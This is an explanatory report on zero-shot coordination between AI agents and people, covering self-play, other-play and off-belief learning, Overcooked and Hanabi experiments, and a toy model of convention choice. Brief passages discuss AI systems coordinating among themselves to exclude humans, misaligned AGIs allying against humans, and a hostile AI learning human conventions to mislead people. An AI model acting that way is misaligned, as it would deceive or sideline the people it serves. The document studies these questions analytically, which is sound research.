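# What coordination failure with humans implies for AI-human cooperation by default

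## What is zero-shot coordination, and what is it said to show about AI and humans?

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner one has never met, without practicing together or agreeing on a policy beforehand. Two strangers carrying a sofa through a doorway do this without much thought, but AI agents often cannot. An agent that learns a team game by playing with other AI agents may score very well with them and then badly with a person, even though the agent and the person receive the same reward and so have no conflicting goals. This is an engineering problem for the people who train such agents. It also bears on a wider dispute over whether AI systems will cooperate with humans by default, meaning without anyone making a particular effort to ensure it.

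*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a published talk, gives one reason to expect AIs to cooperate: "Competition creates cooperation." Where many selfish agents compete, those that band together beat those that fight alone, so selection favours cooperation and the traits that sustain it, such as affection for partners and anger at cheats. The speaker thinks a world of many AIs might well arrive at something similar, provided that the agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved, and can communicate well enough to strike deals. The speaker also suspects that AIs could cooperate with one another far better than people do, since they could pass internal states directly between models. Humans would then be "kind of sitting on the sidelines" unless brain–computer interfaces let them join in.

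In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower result about what a user gets when misaligned models compete. In one example, a doctor consults several diagnostic models, each of which aims for good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. The favouritism cancels when averaged over all the companies, so the doctor's aims lie in the "convex hull" of the models' aims, meaning that some weighted average of theirs matches hers. Formally, there are weights wᵢ and a constant c such that Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c stays within a small ε of her utility u(a, y) for every action a and every state of the world y. Given that condition, and some further assumptions about how she uses the models, competition among the providers leaves her about as well off in equilibrium as one perfectly aligned model would, even if none of the models becomes friendly.

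*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes much further and argues that superintelligence would be benevolent. One result that would change its author's mind is an experiment in which more intelligent systems defect more when several of them interact. Failing to coordinate with someone is different from defecting on them, so the coordination results don't show this, though they can look like partial evidence for it.

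### Coordination and cooperation

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the parties want the same outcome. Cooperation means acting for joint benefit when the parties' interests at least partly differ.

An agent with only goodwill toward its partner can still fail to coordinate with it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes two people whose phone call drops. Both want to resume it, but they can only do so if one calls back while the other waits. If both call or both wait, they fail, though neither has been selfish. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows a failure to cooperate instead, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Two players who defect may have understood each other perfectly, so understanding a partner isn't enough to make an agent cooperate.

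Each notion has its own kind of game. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* defines a common-payoff game as one in which all agents work towards a shared goal and receive the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) built one from the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and every soup served earns both of them 20 points. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on one called the Bargaining Table. Two players look at disks on a board, and each assigns every disk to one of them without consulting the other. If they agree on a disk, the assigned player gets its value. If they disagree, both get a penalty of 20 percent of that value. Both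 players therefore want to agree, but each would rather be the one who gets the disk.

As the example suggests, the border is not sharp. Lewis borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling the idea of a spectrum of games from pure conflict to pure coordination. One of Lewis's own examples is close to pure coordination but not quite there, because two people want to meet but each prefers a different place. Most mixed-motive games contain a coordination problem of this sort, since parties who are willing to make a deal must still settle on the same one. A player who is good at games near one end of the spectrum need not be good at those near the other. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that language models did particularly well in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma-type games but played less than optimally in another kind of game.

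The field's vocabulary makes the two notions easy to confuse. Machine-learning papers often call a common-payoff game "fully cooperative", so an experiment on "cooperative" agents may involve no conflict of interest.

### Conventions and focal points

Lewis wanted to explain how people can have conventions, especially those of language, that nobody ever agreed on. He starts from situations with more than one equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a combination of actions such that no one could have done better by acting differently alone. For example, drivers on a two-lane road care little whether they keep left or right as long as the others do the same, so everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. A convention is a regularity that solves a problem of this kind, although another would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention*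 (2007) notes that driving on the right in the United States is a convention, whereas eating and sleeping are not, though everybody does them. On Lewis's account, people keep to a convention because each wants to match the others and expects them to keep to it. *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) sets out to refute this account, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) judges that it is still arguably the received view in philosophy.

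That last note also argues that a single individual can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that let a person's past and future selves coordinate. An agent that practises only with copies of itself is in much the same position, and it can build up a rich set of conventions that no one else has ever seen.

Focal points can help people or systems coordinate without the history that conventions usually need. A focal point is an option that they pick without communicating because it stands out to them. The idea comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the American Economic Association, Schelling asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate, and many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. He was equally interested in bargaining, and told an interviewer from the Richmond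 Fed that even in open negotiation, something has to bring people to a common expectation of the outcome.

Aharon and colleagues describe a game in which two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win if the numbers match. Players who choose at random win one time in a hundred, but people do much better because they tend to pick 1, 50 or 100. These numbers have no advantage in the payoffs, but they stand out to people who share a certain background. A partner with a different background may find other numbers more obvious. Aharon and colleagues also gave seven open-weight language models two sets of questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models matched one another about as well as people did on the first set, but clearly less well on the second, where they tended to choose the middle option.

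### Self-play, cross-play and the stranger

The standard way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent's partners are copies of itself. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what an agent has observed, and J(π¹, π²) is the expected reward when the first player uses policy π¹ and the second uses π². In a common-payoff game, self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes J. Cross-play measures J when π¹ comes from one training run and π² from another.

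Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game of ten levers to show that an agent can score far higher with its own copy than with an agent from another training run. Two players each pull one lever. If they pull the same one they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. In self-play, an agent and its copy learn to pull the same lever worth 1 and score a perfect 1.0. An agent from a separate run also learns to pull a lever worth 1, but not necessarily the same one. If the levers have no labels and each agent settles on one of the nine by chance, the two match one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. Two strangers who thought about what strangers can agree on would both pull the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose, and get 0.9 for certain. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021),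 in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a higher-stakes version in which robots learn in self-play to avoid collisions by swerving. Each run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time when they meet.

In both examples the stranger is another AI. Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination more narrowly than the phrase suggests. They assume that both partners have prepared for strangers and that they share no labels or background that could supply a focal point. People fit neither assumption very well, because they have not run the agent's learning algorithm and they bring a great deal of background. Still, Treutlein and colleagues count coordination with humans among the aims of the research. Testing with people is expensive, so researchers often substitute a human model, a program trained on records of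 human play to imitate a human partner.

These are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same score. Self-play has produced superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker, but in those games one side's loss is the other's gain. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why this difference matters. In the competitive example, an agent that expects best play from its opponent aims for a safe 3 points, and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff example, the agent aims for the branch worth 8, but the human makes an unexpected move and both get 1.

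### The argument

The case against cooperation by default draws on several separate literatures. Reconstructed, it has five steps.

1. Training rewards an agent for succeeding with the partners present in training.
2. Several conventions often succeed about equally well.
3. So agents that train with AI partners settle on conventions that people need not share.
4. AI systems now increasingly interact with one another.
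5. So nobody should expect good coordination with humans by default, and AI systems may coordinate without them.

The first step in the argument is mathematical and nearly true by definition. The training objective averages reward over the partner distribution, the mix of partners the agent meets. If those partners are all copies of the agent, nothing in the objective depends on how well the agent would do with a person.

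When a game has symmetries, it is also a mathematical fact that several conventions can succeed equally well. Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both players' policies in the same way leaves their joint reward unchanged, so applying the symmetries to one best solution produces others, as with the nine levers. How often tasks outside the laboratory have this structure is an empirical question.

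In the third step, the claim that people *need not* share the agents' conventions follows from the first two steps, but whether they in fact share them has to be observed. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which partners see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured the overlap by comparing how often plays failed with how often they should fail if players took hints only literally. Human plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than predicted, and plays by the most convention-reliant agents in the series about 22 points less often. In common situations the two groups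 looked much alike. The main difference was a human habit of giving hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, which no agent in the series had learned to exploit nearly as much. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so the figures describe trained human play.

Step 4 is an empirical claim about deployment, and games have no bearing on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that agents built on large language models increasingly work alongside agents that other developers built independently. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) likewise observe in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* that LLM agents increasingly coordinate in multi-agent systems.

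The conclusion extrapolates in two ways. It applies a finding about small agents in games to general-purpose systems with a different training history. It also predicts exclusion, in which AI systems coordinate with one another in ways that people cannot follow, join or benefit from, whether or not anyone intends it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has warned about this outcome. Exclusion requires AI systems to coordinate well with one another, which the lever-pulling agents from separate runs did not do, so its proponents need a further reason to expect it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that better reasoners converge on the same correct answers, so superintelligent systems would think more and more alike and could predict each other well, whatever their goals.

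Even if all five steps hold, the conclusion is about coordination, while the hope it opposes is about cooperation. The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that systems which fail to coordinate with people when everyone wants the same thing will also fail to cooperate with them when interests diverge.

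## Why do agents trained together settle on conventions that people do not share?

Agents that train only with one another pick up private conventions because their training measures how well they do with one another and nothing else. Hu and colleagues write the objective of self-play as

π* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

where J is again the expected reward when the two players follow policies π¹ and π². Spelled out, J is E[Σₜ γᵗRₜ], the average over many games of the reward Rₜ at each step t, with a factor γ that discounts later rewards. This average depends on the rules, on chance and on the two policies, and both policies belong to the agent in training. A person's way of playing, πᴴ, doesn't appear. The agent's score with a person, J(π¹, πᴴ), could be anything at all without affecting what it learns. If two policies do equally well with their own copies and a person could follow only one of them,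 nothing in the objective favours that one.

Chance then tends to determine which convention the agents settle on. Suppose there are just two levers, and the players get 1 if they pull the same one. If the agent and its copy each pull the left lever with probability p, their expected reward is p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½ and rises on either side. An agent that starts at 51 percent left therefore gets slightly more reward by pulling left more often, so training pushes it to always pull left, while one that starts at 49 percent ends up always pulling right. The random numbers used to set up the network before training can be enough to determine which lever it ends up pulling.

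The same thing happens in longer games such as Hanabi. One of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Adding more AI partners doesn't put πᴴ into the formula either. Hu and colleagues also trained a whole population of Hanabi agents together, but the agents still did not play well with those from other runs.

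### Why the same training works for chess

Self-play also leaves people out of the objective in chess, where this does no harm. In two small examples from Carroll and colleagues, a human's mistake raised the AI's score from an expected 3 to 7 in the competitive game, but lowered it from an expected 8 to 1 in the common-payoff game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with an optimal policy scores at least as much as it expects from best play, whatever its opponent does. In a common-payoff game, the agent plans around its partner's best move, so a partner who does something else can only lower the score or leave it the same.

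Conventions also matter less in zero-sum games. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all optimal policies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, a result that goes back to John Nash. If two training runs find different optimal policies, each does as well against the other as it did against its own training partner. In the lever game, by contrast, "both pull lever 1" and "both pull lever 2" are each optimal, but a player from the first pair and a player from the second get nothing together.

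In these examples, the person has often chosen a different plan that would have worked, so Carroll and colleagues' description of the person's move as a mistake can be misleading. In one of their kitchen scenes, a soup is ready to serve and another pot still needs onions. The fastest plan is for the person to add an onion while the agent serves the soup. The person instead goes for a plate, and an agent that expects the fastest plan also goes for a plate. If the agent had fetched the onion, the soup would still have reached the counter.

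### Other-play removes conventions based on labels

Hu and colleagues' method, called other-play, keeps most of self-play but stops the two copies from relying on labels that a stranger would not share. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. In Hanabi, they are all the ways of swapping the five card colours. At the start of each training game, the program picks a random relabelling for each player, and each player sees and acts in its own relabelled version. The objective becomes

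π* = arg max E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ is a relabelling picked at random from the list and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

In the lever game, this changes which lever an agent should pull. An agent can no longer agree with its copy on "lever 3", because the copy's lever 3 is now equally likely to be any of the nine. Suppose each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the nine at random. Their expected reward is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. At p = 0 this is about 0.11, which is what self-play agents from separate runs get on average with each other. The maximum is 0.9, at p = 1, so other-play agents pull the 0.9 lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 30 training runs, they did so both in training and with partners from other runs.

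Other-play works here only because one lever differs from the rest. If all ten levers paid 1 and had no labels, two strangers would match at best one time in ten on average. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents in this position as having no signal to coordinate on, and proposes letting each see what its partner is attending to.

The odd lever is also a good choice only if the partner has prepared in the same way. An agent that pulls it with a self-play partner scores nothing, because that partner never pulls it. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do as well as possible with a population of self-play agents would pick at random among the nine levers worth 1, and succeed one time in nine. Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best learning method for a pair of designers who both adopt it, but the proof does not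 cover a human partner, who has not adopted it.

In Hanabi, adding other-play raised agents' scores from 2.52 to 15.32 when they were paired with partners from other training runs. It also raised the score of a stronger version, which also learned to predict whether each card was playable, from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues report better scores with human partners too.

But some conventions survive the shuffling. An agent that treats all colours alike is unaffected when red and blue are swapped, so it can still give "any colour hint" a secret meaning. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play agents in Hanabi also tend to settle on hints about a card's number, which is also a convention. In a later experiment, they scored an average of 22.81 with a partner that used number hints and 4.05 with one that used colour hints.

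### What counts as having no prior agreement?

Treutlein and colleagues defined coordination without labels precisely and found a gap in the original proof. In their label-free coordination game, several designers each choose a learning algorithm. Each designer then receives a copy of the same problem with the labels randomly shuffled, trains a whole team on it and keeps one member. These members then play together, and all the designers receive the resulting score. The problem is to find one algorithm to recommend to every designer.

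Other-play can fail at this because it may have several best solutions. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. Matching scores 1 and failing to match scores −1. In the first round the players can only guess. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Both rules maximize the other-play objective, with an expected total of 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they fail to match in the second round, and their expected total is −0.5.

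The designers could agree in advance on a rule for breaking such ties. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a tie-breaking rule is optimal in their game, and they build such a rule by having a fixed, randomly initialized neural network score the candidate policies. They reject this as a solution to zero-shot coordination because the setting is meant to exclude arbitrary rules that designers agree on beforehand. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

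Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested part of this worry. They wrote 22 variants of other-play that differed in network design and other details, trained eight agents with each, and dropped the eleven variants whose agents played badly even with themselves. In the card game Yokai, the remaining agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is no meaningful difference. This supports other-play, but the evidence comes from one game, and one team wrote all the variants. Independent developers would probably differ on more than the settings tested here.

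### Off-belief learning removes meanings that partners read into actions

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second method, which doesn't need a list of symmetries. A partner can learn two kinds of information from an action. If a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, the rules guarantee that the card is green. The partner may also infer that the card is safe to play, but only if the two share a convention that the hint means this. Hu and colleagues call the first kind of information "grounded", and off-belief learning trains an agent to use only that kind.

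The method does this by treating the past and the future differently. When the agent interprets what has already happened, it assumes that a fixed policy π₀ made every move. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁, the policy it is learning. The value of a situation is

V(τⁱ) = E[V₁(τ)], averaged over τ ~ B₀(τⁱ)

where τⁱ is what player i has seen and done so far, V₁(τ) is the expected reward if everyone follows π₁ after the full history τ, and B₀(τⁱ) is the belief about that full history on the assumption that π₀ produced it. If π₀ picks its moves at random, a past move reveals nothing about why the player made it. All that remains is what the rules guarantee.

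Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can turn a lamp on or leave it off with no penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet for a penalty of 5, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, which scores +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5. Self-play agents learn to use the lamp, but some learn that "on" means dog and others that it means cat. When the researchers paired agents from ten runs, about half the pairs scored +10 and the other half −10.

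Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had chosen at random, so he learns nothing from it. A guess is then worth 0 on average, and he does better to quit for 0.5. Alice plans for this, so using the lamp would get her only 0.5. Quitting would get her 1 and removing the barrier gets her 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes it, and every run reaches this same answer.

Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in games where players take turns, off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in choosing actions. Separate runs should therefore agree, apart from training errors. In Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs. The designers can then repeat the process with the first-level policy as π₀, so that second-level agents assume their partner has been giving useful factual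 hints. At the fourth level, the averages were 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play agents on the same network had a larger gap, averaging 24.14 and 21.77.

The lever game differs because both players move at once. There is no past action to reinterpret, and in one-step games of this kind off-belief learning is identical to self-play. The designer can impose an order in which the second player cannot see what the first has done, but the second player then assumes that the first pulled a lever at random. Under that assumption, the nine levers worth 1 look equally good, and each looks better than the lever worth 0.9. Both players therefore spread their choices over the nine and match one time in nine.

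Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a third method in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Their first-level agent learns to play well with a random partner, their second-level agent learns to play well with the first, and so on. Training the levels one after another produced arbitrary "handshakes" because each agent overfitted to the finished agent below it. Training all the levels at once largely prevented this. Another weakness, which off-belief learning avoids, is that a first-level agent expects its partner to keep acting at random. In the pet game, it therefore quits for a reward of 1 instead of removing the barrier.

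### Why this does not teach an agent human conventions

All three methods work from the structure of the game, but many human conventions depend on something outside it. Other-play stops an agent from relying on its own arbitrary choices without teaching it which ones people make, and it even discards some of the information people use to choose. If the levers stood in a row and all gave the same reward, many people would probably pull the first one, but an other-play agent that treats the levers as interchangeable has no way to prefer it.

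Agents that start by reading actions literally can learn some conventions that people use, especially when designers repeat the process over several levels. Fukushima and Puphal found that by the fifth level, agents had learned to treat a colour hint as a sign that a card was playable. When they played a card straight after such a hint, they failed only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with a risk of 41.1 percent calculated from a literal reading. Human players beat the literal prediction by almost exactly the same margin. This convention is a fairly natural step from literal play, since a partner who gives useful hints will often hint at playable cards.

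A less natural human convention is to hint at one card to get another played, which the players' community teaches as the "finesse". Fukushima and Puphal counted 193 human plays of an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card. Under a literal reading of the hints, these plays had a 69.6 percent chance of failing, but only 5.7 percent failed. Fifth-level agents rarely make such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express the finesse, because agents at each level interpret hints through a fixed policy in which hints never carry this meaning.

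*Off-Belief Learning* mentions two more human habits that its method misses. People try to discard cards as predictably as possible, and they often adapt to a partner and establish new conventions during a single game.

Agents built on language models have access to labels and wording, which may also help them coordinate. These cues can also mislead them. In a version of the pet game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave the lamp opposite meanings, and each treated its own as the natural one.

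### When would AI systems adopt the human convention?

The discussion so far covers training without people. In use, AI systems meet both people and other AI systems. A simple model, created for this report, illustrates how that mix might affect which convention they choose.

Suppose a share q of an AI system's partners are human and the rest are AI systems. People all use convention H, while AI systems can use H or another convention, A. Two partners get a reward of a if both use A, h if both use H, and 0 if they use different conventions. Let A be slightly more efficient, with a = 1 and h = 0.9.

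If every AI system uses A, each succeeds only with other AI systems and earns an average reward of (1 − q)a. If every AI system uses H, each succeeds with everyone and earns an average of h. AI systems would therefore do better if they all used H whenever q, the share of their partners who are people, exceeds 1 − h/a, which is 0.10 here. This counts only the AI systems' own reward, and counting people's reward as well would strengthen the case for H.

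But each system chooses alone. If all the others use A, a system that stays with A gets (1 − q)a and one that switches to H gets qh. Switching is better only when q > a/(a + h), or about 0.53. When q is between 0.10 and 0.53, AI systems can be stuck on A even though they would all do better if they moved to H together. The table shows the case where 30 percent of partners are human.

| What AI systems do | Average reward | With q = 0.3 |
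|---|---|---|
| All use A | (1 − q)a | 0.70 |
| One switches to H, the rest use A | qh for the one that switches | 0.27 |
| All use H | h | 0.90 |
| One uses A with AI systems and H with people, the rest use A | (1 − q)a + qh − c for that one | 0.97 − c |

A large enough group of AI systems could break the deadlock by switching to H. A system benefits from switching once the share of its partners using H passes 0.53, whether those partners are people or AI systems. With q = 0.3, this happens when about a third of the other AI systems have switched, and the rest then have a reason to follow. Researchers have looked for tipping points of this kind in populations of language models.

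The last row of the table shows a solution that an AI system could adopt without a group. It could use A with other AI systems and H with people, but it would lose c per interaction because it has to know both conventions and tell which kind of partner it has. This is better than using A alone whenever qh > c. With q = 0.3, c has to be below 0.27, which doesn't seem demanding. If only 1 percent of partners are people, though, c has to be below 0.009.

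Economists call a similar choice the bilingual game. In *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), people choose one of two technologies or pay extra for an interface that works with both. In its example, a population with many users of the interface tends to move on to the better technology. *Diffusion of innovations in finite networks* (2019) shows that a bilingual option can instead preserve the existing convention on some networks and at some costs.

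With AI systems, the second outcome looks more likely if they use H only with people and A among themselves. Their AI partners' use of A would then give them no reason to drop it. If c is below (1 − q)(a − h), or 0.07 in the example, AI systems do better by using both conventions than they would if everyone used H. People would still get good service in H.

The model leaves out several factors. People can learn A, just as Hanabi players learn the finesse, and a convention that is easy to teach might spread from AI systems to people. Some failures also do more harm than others. If a failure with a person is valued at −10 instead of 0, as it might be for a robot that bumps into someone, a lone system gains by switching to H once q exceeds a/(a + h + 10), or about 0.08. If failures between AI systems are the ones valued at −10, the threshold rises to about 0.92. This harm affects the system's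 choice only if the reward accounts for it. People also don't all share one convention, so a system that has learned H in one place may need another somewhere else.

The share of an agent's partners who will be people in use affects what it learns only if training reflects that share. In pure self-play q is 0, so training never favors learning H if doing so has any drawback, however many people the agent will meet later.

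An AI system in the model is indifferent to H, not hostile to people. When it uses A with a person, both get 0, so it loses reward every time they fail to coordinate. A hostile system would gain from the person's loss, and might take the trouble to learn H, since knowing someone's conventions makes it easier to mislead them. The system in the model would adopt H if people made up more of its partners or if H were easier to learn. Its indifference can still serve people badly. With q = 0.3 and no bilingual option, every interaction between a person and an AI system fails, and a developer who switched its own system to H would reduce that system's average reward from 0.70 to 0.27.

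## How do agents trained without people fare with human partners?

Agents trained only with copies of themselves usually do badly with people, but agents trained with a wider range of AI partners can do well. Most of the experiments behind both findings date from 2019 to 2023 and used small neural networks trained on a single game. They are outdated as a guide to what AI can do now, but they are still evidence of how training partners affect cooperation with people, because each one paired a person with an agent whose training partners were known and recorded the score.

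### Self-play in a shared kitchen

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues ran their *Overcooked* experiment in five kitchens, most of which they designed to make coordination hard in a particular way. In Cramped Room, the two cooks easily bump into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to settle on walking clockwise or anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination, neither can serve a soup without the other's help.

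For each kitchen, the researchers kept 12 to 17 games that people had played with other people. They split these games into two sets and trained a human model on each by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict a person's next action in a given situation. One model served as a training partner for an agent. The other, which they called the proxy, took the place of a person in the tests, so no agent was tested with the model it had trained with.

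The study compared three main kinds of agent. The first learned by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents practised with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. The third trained with the human model. In most kitchens, it had to start in self-play and switch to the human model gradually, because agents paired with a competent model from the start tended to let the model do all the cooking.

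In games of 400 time steps, the self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with the human model did much better. The proxy's weak play can't explain the whole gap, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored far more with it than the self-play agents did.

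Private conventions may not be the whole explanation either. Carroll and colleagues also tested a planning program that computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks and updated it after every step. The program had no training history, so it could not have developed a convention with a partner. Its score still fell steeply with the proxy in the two kitchens where they could run it. Much of the loss seemed to occur because the program planned for a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, and the proxy was much slower.

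With real people the pattern was the same but weaker. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01) only after the researchers removed 41 games from the data. In many of these, the participant had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would fail. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06), but the lead over population-based training remained significant.

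Carroll and colleagues suspect that the effect shrank because people, unlike the human proxy, adapt during a game. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried a finished soup along one particular route, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept trying to move in one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. Testing with a proxy that never adapts therefore makes self-play look worse than it is. But a decent team score can also be the result of the person doing all the adjusting, which the score doesn't show.

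Training with a human model did not help in every layout. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the model imitated people poorly, and the agent trained with it learned to expect the wrong behavior from human partners.

### Scores and opinions in Hanabi

Players can see everything in *Overcooked*, including what the other cook is doing. *Hanabi* depends much more on understanding what a partner means by a hint, and a misunderstanding can end the game, because a team loses all its lives after playing three wrong cards.

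Hu and colleagues tested two of their Hanabi bots with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew the game but weren't experts. One bot had learned by other-play, and the other was a leading self-play bot. Each person played one game with each bot, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers used every deck twice, once with each bot and with a different person each time.

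Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points out of 25, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play bot. The other-play teams lost all their lives in 45 percent of games, and the self-play teams in 85 percent. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on 3 and the same on 2. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each bot played only 20 games, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

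The self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with bots from other training runs that differed only in their random numbers, but it scored less than half that with people. Researchers often use such scores between bots, called cross-play scores, as an easier substitute for tests with people. But good cross-play among near-identical bots doesn't show that a bot can play well with people.

For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs of people on hanab.live, and 15 for the best result a rule-based bot had achieved with people at the time. These figures come from different players, and Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives, which other studies may not have done. Still, by this rough comparison, a bot that had never seen a human game did about as well with people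 (15.75) as the best hand-written bot designed to play with them. Bots like it score 22 or so with one another, but much of that gap may reflect the skill of hobby players.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared an other-play bot with SmartBot, a rule-based bot that follows common human conventions. Participants played a series of games with each bot without knowing which was which.

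Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in score between the two bots. This does not prove that the bots were equally good, but it gives no sign that training without people lowered the team's score.

Participants generally preferred the rule-based bot to the learned one. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the learned bot unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team had scored well.

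This kind of dislike is not a coordination failure in the sense used here, since the actions fitted together about as well as with the other bot. It still matters, because a person who doesn't trust a partner may stop giving it information or stop using it. A short experiment that requires people to finish their games would not show this.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* followed up on this in 2025 with a wider range of Hanabi bots, including SmartBot and several levels of off-belief learning. In its study of 241 participants, a team's final score was a poorer guide to which bots people liked than measures of the bots' behaviour, such as how varied their actions were and how well they teamed up with other AI. Cross-play may therefore help predict which bots people prefer, though not necessarily how well people score with them.

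### Where human and AI conventions differ

Scores show that teammates misunderstood each other, but not what they misunderstood. Fukushima and Puphal get closer to identifying this with their convention gap, which measures how much less often plays fail than a literal reading of the hints predicts. The gap was 26.16 percentage points for people and 21.68 for fifth-level off-belief learning agents. The human figure comes from 425 games by 155 players, and a second collection of 1,858 games from the same platform gave 27.62.

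The difference is concentrated in hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. For colour hints of this kind, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the agents. People also make such plays more often, in 2.64 percent of cases compared with 0.28 percent for the agents. Including number hints, people make a little under one such play per human game.

The two gaps also differ in timing. In the first five turns, the gap is already 18.3 points for humans but only 6.8 for the agents. People who arrive with a shared system can use it from the first hint.

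These players come from a community that teaches its conventions, so the figures may be a poor guide to how someone who has just read the rules would fare. A newcomer would not expect the finesse, but might still not realise that a colour hint from an agent means "play this now". A larger gap also does not mean better play. The fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points with one another, while the human games averaged 18.52.

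Fukushima and Puphal compared people playing with people and agents playing with agents, so they did not measure what a mixed team would lose, but one of their experiments offers indirect evidence. They blocked both agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which is the agents' most important convention. This lowered the score by about 2 points per game, and many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. They also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap between the agents and the people. The losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. Apparently a team can work around one missing convention but runs out of alternatives when several are missing. A person and an agent with quite different systems would be missing several at once, although an adaptable person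 might find workarounds that the agents in this experiment could not.

### Practice with many AI partners

The results so far come mostly from agents with a very small circle of partners. What a designer would like to maximize is

E[J(π, πᴴ)], averaged over πᴴ ~ P

where π is the agent's policy and P is the unknown distribution of people's policies πᴴ. Every method without people in training puts something else in the place of P. Self-play puts a single policy there, the agent's own. Another option is to fill the gap with many different AI partners, in the hope that people will resemble some of them or at least fall somewhere in between.

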